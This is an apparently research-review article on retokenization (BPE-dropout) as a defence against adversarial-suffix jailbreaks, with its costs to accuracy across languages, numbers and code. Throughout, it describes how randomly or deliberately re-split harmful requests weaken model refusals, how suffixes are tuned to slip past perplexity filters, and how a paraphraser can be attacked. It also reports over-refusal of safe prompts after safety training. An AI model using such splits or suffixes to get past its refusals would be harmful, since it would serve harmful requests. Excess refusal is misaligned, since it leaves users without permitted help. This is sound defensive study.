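Jain, Day and Can also looked inside the model, comparing the vector at the end of a re-split prompt with the vector at the end of the canonical one at many stages of OLMo's training. In most layers the gap narrowed as training went on, which fits the idea that the model learns to rebuild words. The gap grew in the final layer, from which the model chooses its next token. The model learns to treat different splits as nearly the same text for most of its processing, but some of the difference still reaches the output.

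### Languages with fewer whole words

Most tokenizers serve many languages with one vocabulary, and English gets a large share of the entries. In many other languages, even common words arrive in several pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether the English results carry over, with 27 languages, six tasks and three chat models. They report the average drop as a percentage of the canonical score:

| Model | Drop, random split | Drop, single characters |
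|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, Llama lost 12.3% with random splits. The two figures come from different tasks and samplers. Ghosh and Jyothi drew from all possible splits of a text with equal probability, which breaks it into very small pieces, and they re-split the answer options too. When Wolf and colleagues used the same kind of sampler, it made prompts 3.6 times as long. A moderate dropout rate would probably do less damage than the table suggests, but the differences between languages are still informative.

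Languages whose words the tokenizer breaks into more pieces generally lost more. Ghosh and Jyothi examined this question by question, with a model of the form

log-odds of a correct answer after the re-split = *a* + *b* × *C* + *c* × *F*

where *C* is 1 if the model answered correctly with the canonical split and 0 if not, and *F* is the number of canonical tokens per word. A negative *c* means that questions already in many pieces suffer more. They found −1.11 for English, −0.97 for Chinese, −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque. One extra token per word thus cuts the odds of a correct answer by about two thirds in English, but only by about 13% in Italian and Basque. (One extra token per word is a big step in English, where most common words are a single token.)

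The word-recovery results suggest a reason. When a common English word is split, the model still has a stored vector for the whole word, which it can try to recover. A word that always arrives as four pieces has no such vector, so the model has learned it only as that sequence. Splitting it differently removes the only form the model saw in training. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and others are possible. Words in many pieces tend to be rare, and languages with many such words tend to have less training text. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their data can't separate these causes.

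Moving the token boundaries can lower accuracy even when the number of tokens hardly changes, so longer prompts alone do not explain the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test using only splits that were at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 77.3% to 74.2% in Croatian. English accuracy barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%.

The pattern also has exceptions. One test matched sentences with their translations by comparing the models' internal vectors. European languages with plenty of training text lost the most accuracy, though they had also started with the highest accuracy. Chinese, Japanese and Korean lost comparatively little, and Thai was the most sensitive. Zheng and colleagues had also found that splitting Chinese questions into characters lowered Qwen's scores by only two to four points.

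Qwen's tokenizer already cuts languages such as Gujarati, Tamil and Kannada into nearly single characters, which leaves little to re-split. A typical Gujarati sentence has about a dozen valid tokenizations in Qwen's vocabulary, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ in Gemma's, so random splits of Kannada questions lowered Qwen's score by only 3 points and Gemma's by 12. For such a language, retokenization on Qwen would do little harm to a benign prompt, but it would also hardly disrupt an attack written in the same script.

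Larger models also lost less on a multilingual reading test, where random splits lowered Qwen3's score by 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 12.0% with 8 billion and 10.8% with 14 billion.

### Numbers, code, names and negation

A canonical split is not always the best one for the task. Long numbers show this most clearly. Llama's tokenizer groups digits into threes from the left, whereas people who write numbers with commas group them from the right. One of the sums that Zheng and colleagues print is 8492079913 + 4877278482:

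| Grouping | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical, from the left | 849, 207, 991, 3 | 487, 727, 848, 2 |
| From the right | 8, 492, 079, 913 | 4, 877, 278, 482 |

When digits are grouped from the right, the last token always represents units, the one before it thousands, and the one before that millions. The model can add group by group: 913 + 482 is 1,395, so 395 stays and 1 carries over to the thousands. When digits are grouped from the left, the value of *849* depends on how many digits follow it. Here it stands for 849 × 10⁷, but at the start of a nine-digit number it would stand for 849 × 10⁶, so the model needs the number's length to work out the value of any group.

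Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers with the digits split into tokens in two ways. Its accuracy was 36.5% with the canonical grouping and 70.2% when the digits were grouped from the right.

BPE-dropout can't produce this improvement. Llama's tokenizer cuts a long number into groups of three before it applies any merges, so dropping merges can only break those groups further. *849* may become *84* and *9*, but the boundary after the 9 remains, so *492* can never form. The number will probably end up in irregular pieces, such as *84*, *9*, *207*, *9*, *91* and *3*. None of these studies measured how well a model adds such numbers. All three models in Zheng and colleagues' tests lost accuracy on school mathematics problems, but those problems also contain many words, so the split numbers may not be the cause.

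Splitting text into characters helped with other tasks that depend on spelling. Llama's accuracy at counting how often a letter appears in a word rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, and its accuracy at finding words to fit an acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%.

Re-splitting prompts has had mixed effects on tasks involving code. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama to pick the right description of a piece of code from four options, splitting the prompt into characters raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9%. They suggest that characters give the model more direct access to spelling. In experiments by Jain, Day and Can, random splits lowered the average success rate at writing code. The tasks, models and splits all differed, so we can't safely conclude that re-splitting helps with reading code and harms writing it.

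No test measured the effect of splitting names alone. The nearest evidence comes from factual questions, which contain many names. With random splits, scores on WikidataQA, where the model completes factual statements, fell by 7.6 points for Qwen, 12.4 for Llama and 28.8 for OLMo. Names are worth testing separately because the misspelling result suggests that a model might replace one name with another. If it mistakes a split "farmer" for a typo, it will correct it to "farmer", which is harmless. If it mistakes a rare surname for a typo, it may correct it to a more common one and answer about somebody else. The rest of the sentence often shows which verb was meant, but it may fit several names.

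Negation also often depends on a small piece of text. In "unrelated" or "useless", a few letters reverse the sense of the word, and tokenizers often split such words without regard to their structure. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, tested English models with various tokenizers and found that they could still, on the whole, reliably recognize the negative meaning. But those models had seen the splits in training. BPE-dropout can produce new ones, such as the earlier example [u, n, relate, d], in which no single token stands for "un". A model that recovered *relate* but missed the two letters before it would take the word to mean its opposite. The same could happen with "not". By the rule of thumb from the second section, a dropout rate of 0.4 would split it about two times in three. It is unknown how often such misreadings occur.

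### The cost to ordinary users

Jain and colleagues, in the founding test of the defence, checked its effect on harmless prompts with AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. A judge compares the model's reply to each instruction with a reply from another model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. They used BPE-dropout at 0.4, the rate that had worked best against the optimized suffix:

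| Model | Win rate, canonical split | Win rate, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 53.2% | 48.9% |

Vicuna lost about an eighth of its wins and Guanaco about a twelfth. Jain and colleagues describe performance as "degraded but not completely destroyed".

The loss of understanding may be larger than these figures suggest. Zheng and colleagues included AlpacaEval among their 20 benchmarks, comparing each model's replies to re-split prompts with its replies to canonically split ones, so 50% means no difference. OLMo scored 47.9% with random splits, a loss of just 2.1 points. With the same kind of splits, it lost 23 points on school mathematics and 37 on easy science questions. Everyday instructions often allow many acceptable replies, and a judge may prefer a well-written answer that misses a detail, but the same slip is more likely to make the reply wrong when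 a question has only one right answer. A defender who measures the effect of retokenization only by the general quality of replies could therefore miss a serious loss of accuracy. A fairer check would also include questions with exact answers, long numbers, names and the languages users write in.

Vicuna's lower average win rate could come from slightly worse replies to everything, or from a small number of replies to instructions that it badly misread. These would affect users differently, but the average doesn't distinguish between them. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that re-splitting does little damage to most prompts and a great deal to a few.

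In the example about counterfeit money, Vicuna asked for more context when the prompt was re-split at a dropout rate of 0.8, which leaves few words whole. The prompt also contained a gibberish suffix, so the re-split may not have caused all of the confusion. A request for clarification is one of the better failures because the user knows to try again, whereas a fluent answer to a misread question gives no such warning.

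## Weaker refusals on re-split requests, and training against them

Retokenization can make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, even when the request comes with no suffix or other attack. Jain and colleagues saw signs of this in the founding test, when they re-split plain harmful requests:

| Model | Requests answered, canonical split | Requests answered, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
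| Vicuna-7B | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 78% | 73% |

They suggested that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests split into tokens in the canonical way, and that this ability carried over poorly to other splits.

On their own, these figures support that reading only weakly. Vicuna's rate nearly doubled, but if this experiment used 100 test requests, as another in the paper did, the rise was only about five requests. Guanaco's rate hardly changed, and Falcon's fell by as much as Vicuna's rose. Falcon is also a poor test because it refused only 22% of the requests to begin with, so there were few refusals that re-splitting could weaken.

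The scoring adds to the doubt because it counted a confused reply as an answer if it had no refusal phrase. In Xu and colleagues' later test, Vicuna refused far fewer plain requests when they were re-split, but its replies became only slightly more harmful. Llama 2 still refused all of the requests.

Even a small loss of refusals could outweigh the benefit of the defence, because most harmful requests may carry no suffix. On Vicuna, retokenization lowered the success rate of suffix attacks by 27 points and raised compliance with plain requests by 5. If a share *s* of all harmful requests carries a suffix, the overall change in percentage points is

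change = −27*s* + 5(1 − *s*)

This is zero when *s* is 5/32, or about 16%. If a smaller share of requests carries a suffix, the defence makes Vicuna answer more harmful requests in total. For Guanaco, the threshold is about 4%. Both thresholds are rough, since they depend on the small differences in the table.

### Later evidence

Geh and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that splitting the same text into different tokens can get a model to answer a harmful request. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026), Li, Liu and Wu found that fragmented prompts weaken refusals in five families of open models. Their prompts contained altered characters, so the text changed as well as the tokens.

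Both studies used deliberately chosen changes, whereas a defender re-splits at random. Wolf and colleagues tested random splits on the chat version of OLMo-2-7B. The model gave no unsafe answers to the harmful requests with the canonical split, but it gave unsafe answers on 22.8% of attempts with random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens. The rate was 40.0% when an algorithm searched for the most damaging split of each request.

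The 22.8% may overestimate how much the defence would weaken refusals. Llama Guard judged the replies, and when Wolf and colleagues checked 56 replies it had flagged in an earlier round, only 39 were harmful answers. The requests were also split finely. Adding 21 tokens to a 15-token request would more than double its length, and a moderate dropout rate may break up requests less. Still, a rise from zero is much better evidence that random re-splitting can weaken refusals than the 2023 figures are.

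### Why a model can understand a request but not refuse it

A model learns to read from an enormous amount of varied text, in which pieces of words appear in many contexts, and it becomes partly insensitive to how words are split, as Jain, Day and Can found. Refusal training uses much less text, and that text is more uniform. Li and colleagues searched three public data sets for this kind of training and found no deliberately fragmented prompts among 30,000 examples. In a test on known fragmented prompts, their search caught at least 99%.

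In such data, a word like "counterfeit" nearly always appears as the same tokens. A model can learn to refuse partly in response to those tokens, and this shortcut goes undetected during training. In 2023, Wei and colleagues called this kind of failure mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to unusual inputs that its safety training does not cover.

Further training on canonical prompts can make the problem worse. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on ordinary harmless instructions, the success rate of searched splits rose from 40% to 50%. When they re-split the instructions during the same training, the rate was 41% with light splitting and 33% with heavy splitting.

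#### Two signals inside the model

Wolf and colleagues also looked for the two abilities inside the network, using probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vector at the end of a prompt and predicts something about the prompt. One probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud or weapons. Wolf and colleagues fitted both on canonical prompts and then applied them to 63 new harmful requests:

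| Split of the request | Classified as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Searched | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the largest topic would have been right 35% of the time. Random splits weakened both signals, so they do impair understanding. But the topic probe kept a little over half of its margin over guessing, while the harmfulness probe fell most of the way to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. The searched splits, which had about as many tokens as the random ones, weakened the harmfulness signal much more but didn't weaken the topic signal any further. A split can therefore further suppress the signal for refusal without making the request any harder to understand.

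The network could still refuse once it had that signal. Wolf and colleagues took 80 re-split requests that had drawn unsafe answers. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts and added it to the vectors for these requests. The model then refused 78.7% of the requests and gave unsafe answers to 5.0%. Adding a random vector of the same size left 92.5% of the answers unsafe. Re-splitting had apparently kept the requests from triggering a refusal mechanism that still worked. Adding the average difference isn't a usable defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

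Wolf and colleagues found that the model's margin of refusal on the canonical request was no better than chance at predicting whether a searched split would succeed. This counts against a simpler explanation, that refusals are close calls. A misread detail usually makes an answer a little worse, but a small push at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer. If that were the whole explanation, the requests the model had refused most narrowly should have been the first to get through. The finding also means that a developer can't identify the vulnerable requests by checking how firmly the model refuses them in their usual form, at least where an attacker chooses the split.

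### Training on varied splits

If models refuse poorly because they never saw unusual splits in training, the obvious remedy is to train on some. Jain and colleagues suggested fine-tuning with BPE-dropout but did not try it.

Steger and colleagues tested the general idea in April 2026 by adding random splits during initial training, during fine-tuning, and in the worked examples in a prompt. They measured accuracy on question answering, so their results show whether a model can learn to read varied splits, but not whether it would refuse harmful requests in them.

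Their main fine-tuning test used a Llama model with about a billion parameters and a set of word games, with questions about the letters inside words. They trained on 10,000 questions, each in ten random splits, and then tested on questions whose splits they drew uniformly from all possible ones. As before, α sets the number of cuts relative to the canonical length:

| Splits in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical questions | Change on random splits |
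|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok, α = 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni, α = 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 points |
| Uniform-K, α = 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 points |
| Uniform-K, α = 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 points |

Training with even a few extra cuts removed most of the loss and barely lowered accuracy on canonical questions. Uniform sampling helped most when there were few cuts. With more cuts, the choice of sampler made little difference on random splits, but it still mattered when an algorithm searched for the most damaging split. Under that attack, the canonically trained model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6%. Questions about letters depend unusually heavily on how the tokenizer cuts words, so the loss of 29.8 points is not typical of other tasks.

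The other two stages helped less. Random splits in the initial training of a 50-million-parameter model gave only mild protection until Steger and colleagues also used them in fine-tuning. In the third approach, which needs no training, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples before each question. Re-splitting the questions in those examples with StochasTok raised accuracy on re-split word games from 70.3% to 81.8%, and on re-split school science questions from 71.3% to 74.0%. A defender might similarly put re-split harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, into the system prompt, but whether this restores refusals would need a separate test.

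#### The theory

Steger and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a model's output can move when the new split inserts at most *k* tokens:

γ = √2 · ‖*W*‖ · (*d*/(*d* − 1))² · *C*₁*C*₂ · √*k*

Here *W* is the matrix of stored token vectors, ‖*W*‖ is its size, *d* is the length of each vector, and *C*₁*C*₂ reflects how strongly the attention layer can amplify a change in its input. A smaller γ guarantees a steadier model. The limit grows with the square root of *k*, so quadrupling the insertions doubles it.

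The result covers a single-layer model and gives a worst case, which may be far above what actually happens. It contains no term for the kind of splits used in training, so varied splits can lower γ only if they lead to weights with a smaller ‖*W*‖ or *C*₁*C*₂. Steger and colleagues found that alternative splits of common words had more similar internal vectors after training on varied splits, which fits this explanation, but the formula itself doesn't prove that the training helps.

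#### Does the benefit carry over to other languages?

Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 science questions in English only, then tested it in the 27 languages of their study. With 30 differently split copies of each question, average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonically split ones. The relative loss from re-splitting therefore barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%.

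A comparison run that used 30 identical canonical copies of each question reached 73.7% on random splits, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the extra training and about one point from the variety of splits. The relative loss in that run grew to 9.4%. In this experiment, varied splits mainly kept the model from becoming more dependent on canonical ones.

### Teaching a model to refuse under any split

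Wolf and colleagues trained directly for refusal, with a method called consistency training. They kept one copy of the model frozen and gave it each prompt in its canonical split. A second copy received the same prompt in random splits, and training adjusted it to give the same probabilities for each token of the reply:

loss = Σ KL(P₀(next token | canonical prompt) ‖ P(next token | re-split prompt))

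P₀ denotes the frozen copy's probabilities, and P denotes those of the copy in training. The sum is over the tokens of a sample reply. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The method needs no written refusals because the frozen copy already refuses most harmful requests in their canonical split.

Training re-splits only the prompt, which leaves the correct reply unchanged, so in principle a model can do just as well on re-split prompts as on canonical ones. Wolf and colleagues prove that this no longer holds if the reply is split at random too. In the toy vocabulary, "lowest" has nine equally likely splits under the uniform sampler, and even a perfect model can't predict which one comes next, so its loss on that word can't fall below log 9, or about 2.2. The model also learns to write non-canonical tokens. They made up 42% of its output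 after one run with heavily split replies, compared with less than 0.1% when only the prompts were re-split.

They tested the trained versions of OLMo-2-7B on 200 new harmful requests, with a fresh search for damaging splits against each version. To measure excessive refusals, they used 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones:

| Training | Success of searched splits | Safe prompts refused |
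|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Own replies, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Consistency, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Consistency, harmless and harmful prompts | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Written answers and refusals, re-split prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The third row shows that improving the model's understanding of re-split requests was not enough to restore refusals. Training on harmless prompts removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's final-layer vectors for re-split and canonical harmful requests, yet most of the successful attacks still worked. The training had to include harmful prompts, but training only on harmful prompts made the model refuse 46.5% of ordinary harmless instructions.

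Prompts also had to be split finely. The attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time when splitting made prompts 1.28 times as long, compared with 2.0% when it made them 3.62 times as long. Using more splits of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, cutting the number of prompts to an eighth and using eight times as many splits of each raised the attack's success rate from 2.2% to 20.6%.

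Consistency training had side effects, especially on smaller models. On a test of whether models follow exact instructions, OLMo-2-7B lost 4.6 points, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 21.6 and Gemma-3-4B lost 22.7. Llama-3.2-3B also refused 19% of the safe prompts, up from 6%, while Gemma-3-4B refused slightly fewer than before.

#### A less encouraging set of results

Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of models from their five families to repair refusals, but had much less success. They trained some with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. In the three families where they could rule out the number of training prompts as an explanation, no setting repaired refusals consistently across repeated runs and different sets of prompts.

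Other models were trained on fragmented prompts paired with the desired replies. This stopped the attack in three of the five model families, but only because those models refused more prompts of all kinds, including harmless ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragmented examples are necessary but were not sufficient with their training recipe. Jain and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that a model trained only on harmful prompts soon refuses harmless ones too.

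The two 2026 studies may have had different results because they trained models to imitate different things. In consistency training, the frozen copy answers harmless prompts, so any new refusal of a harmless prompt increases the loss. Training on written refusals has no such penalty unless the developer adds enough harmless examples. The last row of the table above fits this explanation, although two further runs of the same training refused only 9.2% and 11.0% of the safe prompts. The studies also differ in that Li and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and tested attacks that altered the text, while Wolf and colleagues adjusted the whole model and left the text unchanged in their main test.

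Altered text alone doesn't explain the difference. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request, OLMo-2-7B gave unsafe answers 19.5% of the time before consistency training. After training on the mixed prompts, the rate was at most 1.0%, even though the training included no misspellings.

### Would retokenization still work on such a model?

Training of this kind could make retokenization safer but also remove its value as a defence. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. A model that gave exactly the same reply probabilities for every split of a text would interpret re-split questions correctly and refuse re-split harmful requests as reliably as canonical ones. But an optimized suffix that worked in its canonical split would also work just as well after BPE-dropout, so re-splitting would only make the prompt longer.

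Training would also limit attackers, because a suffix could no longer exploit one exact sequence of tokens and would have to rely on its text instead. It might therefore protect against adversarial suffixes, as retokenization was meant to, by leaving fewer effective ones to find.

Wolf and colleagues have some evidence on this. They used a different search algorithm, BEAST, to find new suffixes against each trained model. They also tried a second form of consistency training, which matches the model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt instead of its output probabilities:

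| Model | Suffix success, no training | After matching outputs | After matching vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |

Matching outputs made suffixes more effective on two of the three models, even though it had made all three much harder to attack with searched splits. Matching vectors lowered suffix success on all three, but with serious side effects. Gemma-3-4B lost 54 points on school mathematics, and 41% of its replies to the suffix attack were degenerate text, such as one token repeated over and over, which did not count as harmful. A model that responds the same way however a readable request is split can evidently still be vulnerable to suffixes.

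These models were still somewhat sensitive to splits, however, which might suit a defender better than complete indifference. The training prompts were ordinary sentences. A network can rebuild a familiar word such as "counterfeit" from its pieces, but it has much less to rebuild in a jumble of fragments and punctuation. The model might therefore treat a re-split request as the same request but a re-split suffix as a different string. Training would then protect the refusals while retokenization disrupted the suffix, although the suffix's readable words would probably keep some of their effect.

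An experiment could test this by comparing one model before and after consistency training. Researchers would search for new suffixes against each version, using canonical splits, and then apply BPE-dropout at several rates. At each rate, they would measure how often the model gives harmful answers to requests with the optimized suffix, with a random string of the same length, and with no suffix. They would also measure its accuracy on harmless questions with exact answers. A judge would need to separate refusals from confused replies.

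If the trained model is completely indifferent to how text is split, its results should be nearly the same at every dropout rate, including its rate of harmful answers with the suffix. If it is indifferent only to how readable text is split, its accuracy and its refusals of plain requests should hold steady while the suffix loses its effect as the dropout rate rises. Only the second outcome would give a defender a reason to combine this training with retokenization.

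## Choosing a dropout rate and comparing the alternatives

A defender who can't retrain a model still has to choose a dropout rate, which controls how finely prompts are re-split. A higher rate breaks up more of an attacker's tokens, but it also makes prompts longer and harder for the model to understand.

### What a higher rate does to a prompt

Steger and colleagues measured how fast the disruption grows. They drew 50,000 random splits of a 15-word sentence, using BPE-dropout and the Llama 3 tokenizer, and counted the extra tokens:

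| Dropout rate | Extra tokens, average | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 22.4 | 6 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 53.1 | 29 | 78 |

The sentence's canonical split has about 19 tokens, so a rate of 0.5 roughly doubles its length. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the number of extra tokens by seven, because a skipped merge usually gets another chance at low rates but often doesn't at high ones. The result also varies a lot between draws. At 0.25, some added 14 tokens and others left the sentence in its canonical split.

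At low rates, these counts are smaller than the published algorithm should produce. The last merge that forms a token is the only one available at that point, so it fails with probability *p*. The sentence has 16 tokens of more than one character, so a rate of 0.1 should add at least 1.6 tokens on average, twice what Steger and colleagues counted. Their software probably retried skipped merges. A rate copied from one study may therefore split text more or less finely in another program. It is safer to measure the length ratio on typical prompts and adjust *p* to reach a chosen value, or to use a sampler such as Uniform-K, which lets the user set the number of extra tokens.

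How much understanding a model loses at a given length depends on the model and the task. Steger and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions with up to three added cuts per canonical token. Before each question, the model saw ten solved examples in their canonical split. Its scores fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points on six general multiple-choice tests and by 11.5 points on word games about letters.

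The kind of split also affects how well a model performs. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) found that models did clearly worse when the tokenizer used a shuffled merge list or one with merges deleted. They did almost as well as usual when the tokenizer ignored the list and covered the text with few, long tokens. A compact split might therefore break an attacker's token sequence while barely reducing quality for ordinary users, though Sawada and Goyal did not test it as a defence. But such a split is fixed, so an attacker could tune a suffix to it, and it would leave many common words whole.

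### Why later tests used 0.2 instead of 0.4

In the original test, the dropout rate that worked best against optimized suffixes was 0.4, in the middle of the range tested. Two opposing effects can make a middle rate best. At any dropout rate, the attack's success rate is the share of plain harmful requests that the model answers plus the amount that the suffix adds. Breaking more tokens reduces the amount the suffix adds, but on Vicuna and Guanaco it also increased the share of plain harmful requests answered, because the models refused re-split requests less reliably.

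That best rate applies only if every harmful request carries a suffix. If a share *s* of them does, the overall rate of harmful answers is

*B*(*p*) + *s* × *S*(*p*)

As *s* gets smaller, the suffix term matters less and the best rate moves closer to the one that minimizes *B*. Jain and colleagues give exact figures for two rates, 0 and 0.4, and *B* was lower at 0 on both models.

Most later evaluations used a dropout rate of 0.2, including those by Xu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (an overlapping team) and Qian and colleagues. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) follows Xu and colleagues and attributes the recommendation of 0.2 to Jain and colleagues, who actually called 0.4 optimal. The lower rate seems to have spread by citation. It may be a sensible choice for harmless prompts, but these evaluations did not compare it with 0.4, and Jain and colleagues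 measured the quality of ordinary replies only at 0 and 0.4. Results at 0.2 may understate both how well the defence can work against suffixes and how much it worsens ordinary replies.

### When re-splitting every prompt pays off

At a rate of 0.4, re-splitting reduces the total number of harmful answers only if more than about 16% of harmful requests on Vicuna, or 4% on Guanaco, carry a suffix, as calculated earlier. If the defence lowers compliance by *a* points with a suffix and raises it by *b* points without one, it breaks even when the share of harmful requests with a suffix is *s* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

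Falcon showed the opposite pattern, with compliance rising by 8 points with the suffix and falling by 5 without it. At those rates the defence would help only if fewer than 38% of harmful requests carried a suffix, but this threshold means little because the suffix had never worked on Falcon and both changes could be chance.

The Vicuna threshold is also uncertain, mainly because *b* is only five points and may come from about five requests. The threshold would be under 4% if the true value of *b* were one point, and 27% if it were ten. Even Vicuna's rate with neither attack nor defence is 5% in one of the founding paper's tables and 6% in another.

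Xu and colleagues' results allow a second calculation, at a rate of 0.2. They used two sets of plain harmful requests, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. Combining each set with their results for GCG gives these thresholds:

| Model and plain requests | Threshold, counting refusals | Threshold, using harm scores |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, AdvBench | 28% | 7% |
| Vicuna, HEx-PHI | 22% | 5% |
| Llama 2, AdvBench | 0% | 0% |
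| Llama 2, HEx-PHI | 30% | 2% |

The choice of measure matters more than the choice of model. On HEx-PHI, re-splitting raised Llama 2's share of replies without a refusal phrase from 2% to 15%, but raised the average harm score only from 1.01 to 1.04 on a 1-to-5 scale, so most of the additional replies must have been nearly harmless.

Wolf and colleagues' figures for OLMo-2-7B, a newer model, give a less favourable estimate. Random re-splitting raised unsafe answers to plain requests from zero to 22.8%, and newly searched suffixes succeeded 65.5% of the time on canonical prompts. If re-splitting removed the suffix's whole effect, requests with a suffix would also draw unsafe answers 22.8% of the time. The defence would then break even when about 35% of requests (22.8/65.5) carried a suffix. Those splits were fine, and the two figures come from separate experiments, so a moderate dropout rate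 could do better.

All of these thresholds treat every harmful answer as equally bad, and they leave out fluent jailbreaks and the defence's drawbacks for harmless users. None of these studies measured *s*, the share of real harmful requests that carry an optimized suffix, and the defence could change that share. If attackers gave up on suffixes because re-splitting broke them, *s* would fall to zero and the formula would count only the defence's drawbacks, although removing the defence might bring the suffixes back.

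### Paraphrasing and perplexity filters

In the founding paper's tests, paraphrasing by ChatGPT, which replaces the attacker's text as well as its tokens, cut attack success on Vicuna to 5%. Alpaca, another 7-billion-parameter model, still answered 88% of the attacked requests, but it also answered 95% of requests with no attack added. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of replies to harmless instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. One reason was that ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

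An attacker who knows the paraphraser can also attack it. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and found an input that made it return a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

If every token has a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary sentences score low and most gibberish scores very high. Jain and colleagues set the limit at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their data. They tested one filter that scored the whole prompt and another that scored it in windows of ten tokens. Over five models, the filters caught every prompt with an optimized suffix, except for 1% that got past the whole-prompt filter on one model. On average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of harmless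 instructions and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The windowed filter's figure was 16% when Guanaco computed the perplexity.

Jain and colleagues then changed the suffix search to favour low perplexity as well as an agreeing reply. The new suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack became much weaker. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped the attacker. The attack then succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% of the shorter suffixes passed the windowed filter.

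Xu and colleagues compared several defences on Vicuna, including a reminder in the system prompt to answer responsibly. The table gives the share of replies without a refusal phrase, and the time per generated token relative to no defence:

| Attack | No defence | Re-split, p = 0.2 | Paraphrase | Perplexity filter | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 30% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| GCG | 100% | 42% | 20% | 0% | 42% |
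| AutoDAN | 88% | 76% | 70% | 88% | 70% |
| PAIR | 88% | 76% | 26% | 88% | 48% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 72% | 58% | 83% | 45% |
| Internet templates | 40% | 53% | 32% | 40% | 35% |
| Relative time | 1 | 1.04 | 1.80 | 0.88 | 1.01 |

By this measure, re-splitting did no better than the reminder in any row, and the reminder requires almost no extra computation. Re-splitting compares better on harm scores. Under GCG, replies averaged 1.58 with re-splitting, 1.80 with paraphrasing and 2.76 with the reminder. Xu and colleagues also found that paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score on a test of general helpfulness from 6.70 to 5.76 out of 10, but they did not run that test with re-splitting.

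Perplexity filters work less well than they used to because attackers have moved to text that reads normally. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested 28 kinds of handwritten jailbreak and reports that harmless prompts can have relatively high perplexity, so the filter in effect performs "reverse detection". In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity detector on fluent jailbreaks at five thresholds, and it flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful attacks. Suffix attacks no longer have to look strange either, since BEAST, the search method that Wolf and colleagues used, can produce suffixes with low perplexity.

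### Re-splitting only suspicious prompts

Jain and colleagues thought rewriting defences would be most realistic if they rewrote only the prompts that a detector flagged. Unflagged prompts would reach the model unchanged, and a harmless prompt flagged by mistake would still get a reply, though perhaps a worse one.

On Vicuna, the windowed filter flagged about 15% of harmless instructions. Re-splitting only these would shrink the overall loss in win rate from 6.8 points to about one if it hurt them as much as it hurts the average prompt, though flagged prompts are unusual and may suffer more. Plain harmful requests pass the filter, so the model would read them in their canonical split and refuse them as usual. This removes the break-even problem for as long as the filter keeps catching suffixes.

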